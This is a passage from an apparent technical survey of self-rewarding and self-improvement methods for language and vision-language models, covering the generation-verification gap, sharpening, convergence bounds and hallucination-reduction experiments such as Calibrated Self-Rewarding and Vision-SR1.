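Here $J$ is the average quality of a model's answers by an outside measure, such as an answer key. The current model is $\pi$, and $\pi_w$ is the same model with each answer's probability multiplied by a weight $w$ and rescaled. The weight depends on the model's judgment and, in the simplest case, is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails.

Suppose a model solves the shirt problem correctly in 60 of 100 attempts. Its check passes 80% of the correct solutions and 40% of the incorrect ones, or 48 correct and 16 incorrect. Of the 64 that pass, 75% are correct, so the gap is 15 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides this gap by the room for improvement. Here that is 15 divided by 40, or 37.5%.

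If the check instead passed 80% of the correct solutions and 80% of the incorrect ones, the gap would be zero. It would still pass most correct solutions, but the solutions that passed would be no more likely to be correct than those that failed.

For a single prompt, the definition simplifies to

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where $u$ is an answer's true quality. The covariance, and so the gap, is positive only if better answers tend to get higher weights. It also has to be positive among the model's own answers. A judge might rank human answers well and still have no gap, because it can't tell its own good answers from its own bad ones. The gap is also zero when all the model's answers to a prompt are equally good, or equally bad, however skilled the judge.

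This formalizes the idea that a model can improve through its own judgments only where it is better at ranking answers than at generating them. If training accurately reproduces the reweighted model, answer quality rises by about the size of the gap.

When training raises a benchmark score by more than the gap, the excess must come from something else. Qwen-1.5 7B and 14B improved by more than the gap in their first round on GSM8K. Song and colleagues traced the excess to formatting, because the models had learned to put their final answers where the scoring program checks for them. Formatting may also explain some of the gains in earlier sections, especially for models that started without instruction training.

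### Which models and tasks have a gap?

Song and colleagues tested pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mainly on GSM8K and MATH. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and checked each one once. One type of check used the probability of the word "Correct" as the score. In another, the model explained its reasoning before giving a grade or verdict, which is closer to how self-rewarding models judge.

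The paper reports that the smallest models can't self-improve. With almost every type of check, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B had no positive gap, even though they solved some problems. This is a little too strong for Qwen-2 0.5B, because another table in the paper shows a gap of 3.39 points with the one-word check. With a reasoned grade, its gap was only 0.64 points.

When grades included reasoning, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not. Stronger models are better at checking, but they also make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to find. Song and colleagues separated these effects by having one model check another's solutions. A stronger checker increased the gap, and a stronger solver reduced it. This trade-off might explain why the 8B and 70B Llama models made similar length-controlled gains in the runs by Wang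 and colleagues.

As with the two rubrics, a model's judging ability depends on how it is asked to judge. All medium and large models had a positive gap with reasoned checks, but some medium-sized models had none with the one-word check. Combining checks often widened the gap further. For Qwen-2 1.5B, the gap was 5.27 points with the one-word check, 2.78 with a reasoned grade, and 7.68 when a solution had to pass both.

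The gap also varied by task. This table shows results for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, using the one-word check, and on small sudoku puzzles, using reasoned checks:

| Model | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.87% | 0.04 | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| 7B | 29.09% | 0.79 | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.45% | 0.28 | 8.82% | 16.99 |

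Checking the answer to a factual question usually requires the same knowledge as answering it. A model that doesn't know who wrote a novel can't tell which of its guesses is right. This fits the original loop's failure to improve on Natural Questions, but it doesn't explain why the score fell.

An easily checked task favors self-improvement only if the model has learned how to check it. Checking a completed sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but only the largest models were substantially more accurate on the grids they accepted than on all the grids they generated. For the 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy was nearly three times as high on accepted grids. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw many examples of checking mathematics in pretraining but few of checking sudoku.

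Starting with a larger model did not increase the number of useful training rounds. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, the generation-verification gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds at every size.

They measured quality with known answers, which open-ended requests don't have. Measuring the gap on prompts like AlpacaEval's would require human ratings or another trusted judge. A positive gap also doesn't guarantee that every preference pair is right, because it is an average over many answers.

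### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) asked how a model can improve without outside information. Training a model on its own outputs can't add knowledge it doesn't have. But a model can often score an answer more easily than it can produce a high-scoring one, so its judgments may contain knowledge that its usual answers don't show.

They use the term "sharpening" for putting this knowledge to use. Sharpening shifts probability towards the answers with the highest self-reward, so that the model gives them directly, without a long search. The self-reward could be a written grade, but their theory focuses on the simplest case, the log-probability of the whole answer.

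A model's most likely answer can be hard to find. Suppose an answer starts with "Water" 60% of the time and with "Check" 40% of the time. After "Water", ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After "Check", one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A program that always takes the most likely next word would start with "Water" and produce one of the 6% answers.

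Sampling several complete answers and comparing their probabilities would probably find the one with 36% probability. Training the model on that answer could then make it the usual one. Huang and colleagues prove that once an answer's probability exceeds 50%, choosing the most likely word at each step always produces it.

In tests on seven models and six tasks, sampling 50 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest log-probability was often more accurate than choosing the most likely word at each step. Training on the selected answers also improved performance on the subset of models and tasks where it was tried. High probability was therefore a useful sign of quality in many of these cases, though this isn't guaranteed.

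Sharpening also depends on how often the starting model produces a good answer, because even a perfect judge can only choose from the answers the model writes. If 5% of the model's answers are good, the chance of getting at least one good answer is about 19% with four samples, 30% with seven, and 92% with 50.

Huang and colleagues express this requirement as a coverage coefficient, which is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for sharpening grows in proportion to this coefficient. A method that explores unusual answers can do better under further assumptions, but ordinary self-rewarding methods sample answers from the model as it is.

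### Does the effect of a poor start wear off?

Huang and colleagues analyzed a single stage of training. Fu and colleagues extended the analysis to repeated rounds and concluded that the influence of the starting model decays exponentially. In the loop they study, the reward is the log-probability that the current model assigns to its own answer.

Their measure of the starting model is the policy condition number, which is the same quantity as the coverage coefficient:

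$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $y_0^*(x)$ is its most likely answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has 50% probability for every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 2. A higher $\kappa_0$ means the model spreads its probability over more answers.

Long answers make the number very large. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027, and

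$$\kappa_0 = \frac{1}{0.9^{100}} \approx 38{,}000$$

At 0.99 per token it would be about 2.7. A few uncertain prompts can also dominate $\kappa_0$, because it is an average. If 99% of prompts had a value of 2 and the other 1% had 38,000, the average would be about 380.

Fu and colleagues first prove a limit on what one round can do. For the hardest problems with a given $\kappa_0$, the share of prompts on which the updated model doesn't pass their 50% confidence threshold is at least of the order of

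$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose between. Leaving aside $\log|\Pi|$ and other omitted factors, a $\kappa_0$ of 38,000 would require about 3.8 million samples to bring this limit down to 10%. The original loop trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs per round.

This result shows that no method can guarantee success in one round from a very uncertain starting model unless it has enough samples. Because it is a worst-case result, it doesn't imply that the original loop should have failed.

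Their main theorem covers $T$ rounds. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\right], \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how far the most likely answer stays ahead of the second most likely. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the most likely answer has for any prompt in any round. The second term in the brackets, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially as $T$ increases because $q$ is less than 1. This is the basis for the claim that the effect of a poor start wears off.

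### The starting model is still in the bound

The constant $c$ covers every round, including round 0, so it also depends on the starting model. For every prompt, the starting model's most likely answer has a probability of at least $c$. It follows that

$$\kappa_0 \le \frac{1}{c}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \sqrt{\kappa_0} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}$$

The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so removing it would at most halve the bound. In the 100-token example, $1/\sqrt{c}$ is at least 194 no matter how many rounds follow, so the starting model's uncertainty still affects the guarantee through $c$.

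The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed has the same problem. Fu and colleagues say that the starting model's influence becomes negligible once $T$ is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\log(c\kappa_0)}{\log(1+\sqrt{nc})}$$

Since $c\kappa_0$ can't exceed 1, this number is always zero or negative. The formula therefore implies that even a very poor start would need no rounds of correction, which can't be the intended result.

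The underlying idea could still be right, because a bound can be far worse than what happens in practice. An idealized version of the 100-token example has unlimited data and two possible tokens at each position, chosen independently with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the squaring and rescaling described earlier raise the most likely answer's probability from 0.003% to 29% after one round and 98% after two. The initial uncertainty disappears quickly in this simple case, but the theorem doesn't establish that it would with limited data.

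### A confident model can still be wrong

The guarantee covers the model's confidence, not the quality of its answers. In the 100-token example, if the token with a probability of 0.9 is wrong at one position, two rounds of ideal updates will make the model almost certain to make that mistake.

The theory also leaves out the written judgments that gave self-rewarding its name. A written grade can contradict the model's probabilities, for example when the judge gives a low grade for an arithmetic error in a solution that the model was very likely to write. Log-probability would still rate that solution highly, because it only measures how likely the model was to write it.

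The two rewards can also push answer length in opposite directions. The log-probability reward favors shorter answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of about −10.5, and a 200-token answer about −21.1. In the original loop, written grades led to answers more than twice as long. The issue doesn't arise in the theory because it assumes that all answers have the same length.

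Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is stylized, but argue that it is relevant because other researchers have used it successfully on reasoning tasks. They also argue that exponential decay would produce the large early gains and later plateau seen in the original experiment. This is weak support, because a lenient judge, a loss of variety in the answers and the shrinking gap measured by Song and colleagues would each produce a plateau too. Their detailed results for a specific type of model use one much simpler than a modern language model, and they describe the extension to full-scale models as an open problem.

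Even if the theorem held for real self-rewarding models, it wouldn't mean that weak models catch up with strong ones. In Wang and colleagues' runs, Llama 70B's raw win rate was about 4.5 times the 3B model's after seed training and almost 10 times the 3B model's after four rounds.

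## Does self-rewarding reduce hallucination in vision-language models?

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text. It can describe objects that aren't in the image, an error called visual hallucination. Self-rewarding has reduced this error in several experiments, but the reward usually included information from outside the model. In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) cut the share of captions with an invented object from 48.8% to 21.0% over three rounds. Most of the weight in their reward went to a separate model's score for how well the text matched the image.

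### An error the judge may share

Suppose a photo shows a table with only a bowl, a cup and a fork, and the model writes "A knife lies next to the fork." Forks and knives appear together so often in text that the model predicts a knife. *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes hallucination to language patterns dominating weak or ambiguous visual evidence.

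A judge with the same weights has the same expectation and processes the image the same way, so it may accept the knife or even reward it. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) points to research on "informativeness bias", in which judges prefer a detailed answer even when it conflicts with the image. A plausible explanation can also mislead a judge, according to *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026). If the judge chose the caption with the knife because it was more detailed, DPO would train the model to invent more details.

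### Counting hallucinations

CHAIR compares the objects named in a caption with those known to be in the image. CHAIR-I is the share of all mentioned objects that are invented, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one invented object. If a caption names a table, bowl, cup, fork and knife, and one of them isn't in the image, its CHAIR-I is one in five, and the caption counts as hallucinated under CHAIR-S.

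POPE measures how often a model correctly answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a knife in the image?" MMHal-Bench uses open-ended questions about images, and GPT-4 checks the answers for invented content.

CHAIR checks only objects, so it doesn't detect a wrong color or action. It also doesn't penalize leaving things out, so a caption that mentions only the table gets a perfect score.

### Scoring each sentence

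The method that Zhou and colleagues introduced, Calibrated Self-Rewarding, has no written grades. It scores each sentence while the model is writing:

1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence.
2. Each candidate gets a score that combines its probability under the model with how well it matches the image.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates both continue, so the search produces good and bad answers.
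4. The answer with the highest total score becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest total becomes the rejected one.
5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, using the previous round's model as the reference.

The score for a sentence $s$ is

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

$R_T$ is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. $R_I$ measures how well the sentence matches the image. It is computed with CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text as lists of numbers, which are similar when a caption fits an image. Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9.

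Suppose two candidate sentences about the table have these invented scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Sentence | Image match | Probability | Score, $\lambda = 0.9$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A fork lies next to the bowl." | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.318 | 0.302 |
| "A knife lies next to the fork." | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.256 | 0.384 |

The model assigns the knife a higher probability, so the false sentence scores higher when that probability has most of the weight, but the true sentence scores higher with $\lambda = 0.9$.

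The published formula multiplies the image match by 100, which would make the model's probability almost irrelevant at any of these settings. But Zhou and colleagues report average rewards of around 0.5, so they presumably put the two scores on a similar scale.

CLIP is not a fully independent check either, because LLaVA-1.5, the model being trained, also uses a CLIP image encoder. If that encoder misses a small object, both the model and the CLIP score may miss it.

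### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Zhou and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 on about 13,000 images with prompts, reusing the same set in every round. They also ran a plain self-rewarding baseline, in which LLaVA-1.5 wrote two answers and picked the better one itself. They measured CHAIR on 500 images:

| Model and stage | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | POPE accuracy | Average caption length |
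|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 48.8% | 14.9% | 85.90% | 89.0 |
| 7B, plain self-rewarding | 24.0% | 6.7% | 86.88% | Not reported |
| 7B, calibrated, round 1 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 86.94% | 80.6 |
| 7B, calibrated, round 3 | 21.0% | 6.0% | 87.01% | 83.3 |
| 7B, calibrated, round 5 | 18.3% | 5.4% | 87.16% | 82.1 |
| 13B, before training | 48.3% | 14.1% | 85.90% | 89.7 |
| 13B, plain self-rewarding | 37.0% | 8.8% | 86.58% | Not reported |
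| 13B, calibrated, round 1 | 36.0% | 9.0% | 87.28% | 98.9 |
| 13B, calibrated, round 3 | 28.0% | 7.3% | 87.30% | 107.8 |
| 13B, calibrated, round 5 | 28.0% | 7.3% | 87.18% | 102.4 |

On the smaller model, plain self-rewarding halved CHAIR-S, even though the judge shared the actor's weights and had no outside score to correct it. The calibrated method's 3-point advantage over plain self-rewarding could be noise, since each figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Its 9-point advantage on the 13B model is unlikely to be chance.

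The calibrated method produced fewer hallucinations when the outside score had more weight. On the 7B model, CHAIR-S after three rounds was 40.8% with $\lambda = 0.1$, 28.2% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 21.0% with $\lambda = 0.9$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the reward was based mostly on the model's own probabilities, and the result was much worse than that of the plain baseline, where the model compared two complete answers. That makes sense if the language patterns that produce a hallucination also make it probable.

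However, the image score didn't work well alone. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the 7B model scored 66.61 before training, 67.49 with only the image score, 68.46 with only its own probabilities, and 72.39 with both. The combined score already gave CLIP nine-tenths of the weight, so it is hard to see why giving it the last tenth would remove most of the gain, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain it. One possible reason is that a sentence can match an image well without answering the prompt, but that effect seems too small to explain a drop of nearly 5 points.

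They also compared the 7B model with versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained on outside preferences. CHAIR-S was 29.7% for RLHF-V, which uses human corrections of hallucinated passages, and 40.3% for a model trained on preferences from GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model. Both did worse than the 7B model after three rounds of the calibrated method, but the GPT-4V comparison involved only one round of DPO. The figures also came from an earlier paper.

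These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and hallucinated in nearly half its captions. On Vila 7B, three rounds lowered CHAIR-S only from 31.0% to 28.0%, which is within the margin of error.

### Did the captions describe less?

The 7B model's captions became about 6% shorter over three rounds, which explains little of the improvement. Suppose a caption names $k$ objects, and each is invented independently with probability $h$. The share of captions without any invented object is then

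$$1 - \text{CHAIR-S} = (1-h)^k$$

Before training, 51.2% of captions contained no invented objects. If the model named 6% fewer objects but was just as likely to invent each one, that share would rise only to about 53.5%. CHAIR-S would fall from 48.8% to about 46.5%, far above the 21.0% that Zhou and colleagues measured. On the 13B model, captions became 20% longer while CHAIR-S fell by 20 points.

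The same formula, with CHAIR-I as the value of $h$, estimates how many objects each caption named. The estimate falls from 4.1 to 3.8 for the 7B model and stays at 4.3 for the 13B model. These numbers are only approximate because hallucinated objects probably cluster in certain captions, but they give no sign that the models stopped naming objects.

The models may still have changed which objects they named. POPE accuracy rose by only 1.1 points on the 7B model, while the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell by more than half. The model may have learned to leave out objects it was unsure of without getting much better at recognizing them. Measuring how many of the objects in each image the captions mentioned would help settle this, but Zhou and colleagues didn't do so.

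In one example from the 7B model, the original caption for a photo of a bus mentions a building, several cars, three people and a traffic light. The trained model describes the bus, its destination sign and a single car, then uses part of a sentence to say how noticeable the sign is. A caption can keep much of its length this way while giving less information about the scene.

There is some evidence against a general loss of detail. On LLaVA-Bench in the Wild, a set of 60 questions that includes detailed descriptions, the calibrated method raised the 7B model's score from 63.4 to 71.1. Plain self-rewarding lowered the 7B model's score to 61.2 and the 13B model's from 70.7 to 65.6. Plain self-rewarding may therefore have reduced hallucination partly by leaving out useful content, though 60 questions are too few to establish this.

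Later researchers have tried to use the reward to discourage omission. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *SARGO* that ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If one sentence in a caption is false, training makes the true sentences less probable too. Their method applies updates more selectively. It also rewards answers for keeping or adding correct visual information as well as for making true claims, so a model can't earn the full reward just by leaving things out.

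### Vision-SR1: answering from a description

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, test whether a model has described an image well by taking the image away. Their method uses reinforcement learning based on GRPO and has two passes:

1. The model sees the image and a question. It writes a description, reasons about the question and gives an answer.
2. The same model sees only the question and its description, then answers again.

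Each pass earns a reward for a correct answer, plus a smaller one for the right format. The reward for the second pass is

$$r_{\text{visual}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{a} = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the answer from the description and $a^*$ is the known correct answer.

If the question is how many forks are on the table, the model can answer correctly from the description "A table with a bowl, a cup and one fork" but not from "A neatly set table", which is true but doesn't include the number of forks. The reward therefore favors descriptions with the details needed to answer the question.

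The method needs no labels for the descriptions, but both rewards need the correct answer. For the second reward, the model answers the question from its own description, and the description is rewarded if that answer matches the answer key. Li and colleagues trained on about 47,000 questions from 24 public datasets, covering mathematics, science and general visual questions.

A description can also earn the reward while containing errors. "A table with a bowl, a cup, a knife and one fork" still gives the right number of forks, so the invented knife doesn't lower the reward. The description could also just state the answer, and the model can answer some questions from general knowledge without a description.

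### What did the second reward add?

Li and colleagues compared Vision-SR1 with training on the same data using only the reward for the final answer. HallusionBench, their hallucination test, asks yes-or-no questions that a model can get wrong by ignoring or misreading the image:

| Starting model | Before training | Final-answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.1% | 67.4% | 68.3% |
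| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 71.9% | 74.3% | 75.6% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training with known answers. The second reward added 0.9, 2.3 and 1.3 points. These differences are small and reported without confidence intervals, but all three are positive. The large gain on the 3B model probably comes largely from formatting, because its starting score of 27.1% is well below what random guessing would score on yes-or-no questions.

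The second reward raised the average score across seven benchmarks, including HallusionBench, by 1.7 points for the 3B model, 1.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3.5 for MiMo-VL-7B. None of the seven measures how many objects a model invents in an open-ended image description, so the results don't show whether Vision-SR1 would lower CHAIR.

A second test measured language shortcuts, cases where the model answers correctly although its description doesn't contain enough information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, tried to answer each question from the description, and the description counted as inadequate if Gemini failed. Li and colleagues report that the second reward lowered the average shortcut rate from 10.4% to 9.4% on the 3B model and from 10.1% to 9.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

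Those averages don't match the individual results in the same table. A simple average of the seven rates gives 9.1% and 8.4% for the 3B model, and 8.7% both with and without the second reward for the 7B model. The changes also vary between benchmarks. On HallusionBench, the shortcut rate fell from 9.1% to 6.8% for the 7B model but rose from 8.5% to 10.1% for the 3B model. These results are weak evidence that the reward made the descriptions more complete.

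One possible reason is that the second reward may not train the descriptions directly. The paper's equations apply it to the tokens of the second pass, where the model reasons and answers but doesn't write a description. If the code does the same, the reward mainly trains the model to answer from text. Li and colleagues report a benefit on text-only problems. On the mathematics test MATH-500, final-answer training lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 73.4% to 68.2%, while Vision-SR1 lowered it only to 70.8%.

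In the timing example, the second pass increased training time by only about a quarter, from 10.5 to 13 hours, and didn't require a separate judge.

### Teaching a judge with planted errors

A model can also learn to judge images from mistakes it makes on purpose. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct this way over four rounds. They trained only the judge and didn't use it to improve a model's answers.

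For captions and other long answers, the model writes an answer and then changes details such as colors, numbers or positions. In one example, a downtown area with modern skyscrapers becomes a suburb with colonial buildings. The original answer may contain errors, but the altered version should be worse. For questions with short answers, the model answers each question 16 times, and the most common answer becomes the preferred one if it appears at least five times.

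The judge then compares the two answers in both orders and explains its verdicts. Lin and colleagues kept a pair only if the judge picked the intended answer both times, and they trained the next judge on the explanations that led to those verdicts. The share of data they kept rose from 19% to 43%. A judge that chose at random each time would pass this test 25% of the time, so the starting judge was probably sensitive to the order of the answers.

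They tested the judge on two sets of preference pairs:

| Stage | VL-RewardBench, all | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3% | 30.4% | 49.9% |
| After round 1 | 45.2% | 36.2% | 51.9% |
| After round 2 | 52.1% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| After round 3 | 48.8% | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| After round 4 | 53.8% | 51.4% | 53.9% |

The score for judging hallucination rose 21 points from 30.4%, despite a drop of about 10 points in the third round. It ended close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. To start so far below 50%, the judge must often have chosen the hallucinated answer or failed to give a usable verdict. Training seems to have removed most of that problem without producing a reliable judge. GPT-4o scored 67.6% in the same category.

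The training didn't transfer equally to all images. On Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy in judging correctness rose from 54% to 64% for pairs from one source but fell from 58% to 52% for captions from NoCaps, which covers a wider range of objects. Lin and colleagues suggest that their training images weren't varied enough.

Training the judge on majority answers worked better than training it on known correct answers for visual questions and reasoning, partly because more of the majority-vote pairs survived the filter. When the researchers reduced the two sets to the same size, the advantage shrank but didn't disappear. They suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for a bad reason, such as its style, so a correct label doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

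Planted errors may also differ from the ones a model makes naturally. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained reward models on several kinds of altered captions and images, without human preferences. A reward model's rank on judging benchmarks didn't predict how well it could pick the best of several answers. The only training that improved this ability used the model's own answers, with automatic checks to find the errors. So a higher score for Lin and colleagues' judge may not mean that it would produce better training pairs.

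### Training answering and judging together

In the original loop, Yuan and colleagues hoped that a model that got better at answering would also get better at judging. Some vision-language results suggest that learning to judge can also improve a model's answers. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) describes training Qwen-2.5-VL-7B solely on 40,000 judging examples. The model's answers improved too, matching or surpassing those of several models trained specifically for visual reasoning.

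*Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) jointly trains a model to answer questions about images and then score its own answers, with separate advantages for the two tasks. In use, the model writes several answers and returns the one it scored highest. The reward for answering is based on known answers, so the method is closer to Vision-SR1 than to the original self-rewarding loop.

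A visual judge rewarded only for the right verdict can earn a high reward by guessing or relying on superficial patterns, according to *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026). DeepSeekMath-V2 had a similar problem with invented flaws in proofs and used a meta-verifier to check the verifier's explanations. *OmniVerifier-M1* instead has the judge mark the relevant parts of the image with boxes, which a rule can score. Making a judge refer to visual evidence may help even before training, as *MJ1* (2026) reports for its structured prompts.

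These methods differ mainly in what they take from outside the model:

| Method | From the model | From outside, during training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding on LLaVA-1.5 | A choice between two answers | No labels or scores |
| Calibrated Self-Rewarding | Sentence probabilities, weight 0.1 | CLIP's image scores, weight 0.9 |
| Vision-SR1 | An answer based on its own description | Known answers for both rewards |
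| Self-improving judge | Altered answers, majority votes and explanations | No preference labels or known answers |
| Unified generation and verification | A score for its own answer | Known answers |

The plain LLaVA-1.5 run trained the actor without outside scores, so it is the clearest evidence that a model's own choices can reduce hallucination. The self-improving judge used even less human guidance about what makes an answer good, but nobody has shown that training on its judgments reduces hallucination.

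A vision-language model can also use its own judgments while answering, without being trained further. Zhang (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, found that hallucinations peak at the start of each new part of an answer. Zhang trained a small reward model on the vision-language model's judgments and used it to steer the answer at those points, which halved LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method in which a model rechecks parts of the image when it is uncertain. This raised accuracy on adversarial questions from 75.9% to 80.6% but added about eight times the usual computation. Neither method changes the vision-language model's weights, so a mistaken judgment that spoils one answer can't make the model worse at judging later ones.
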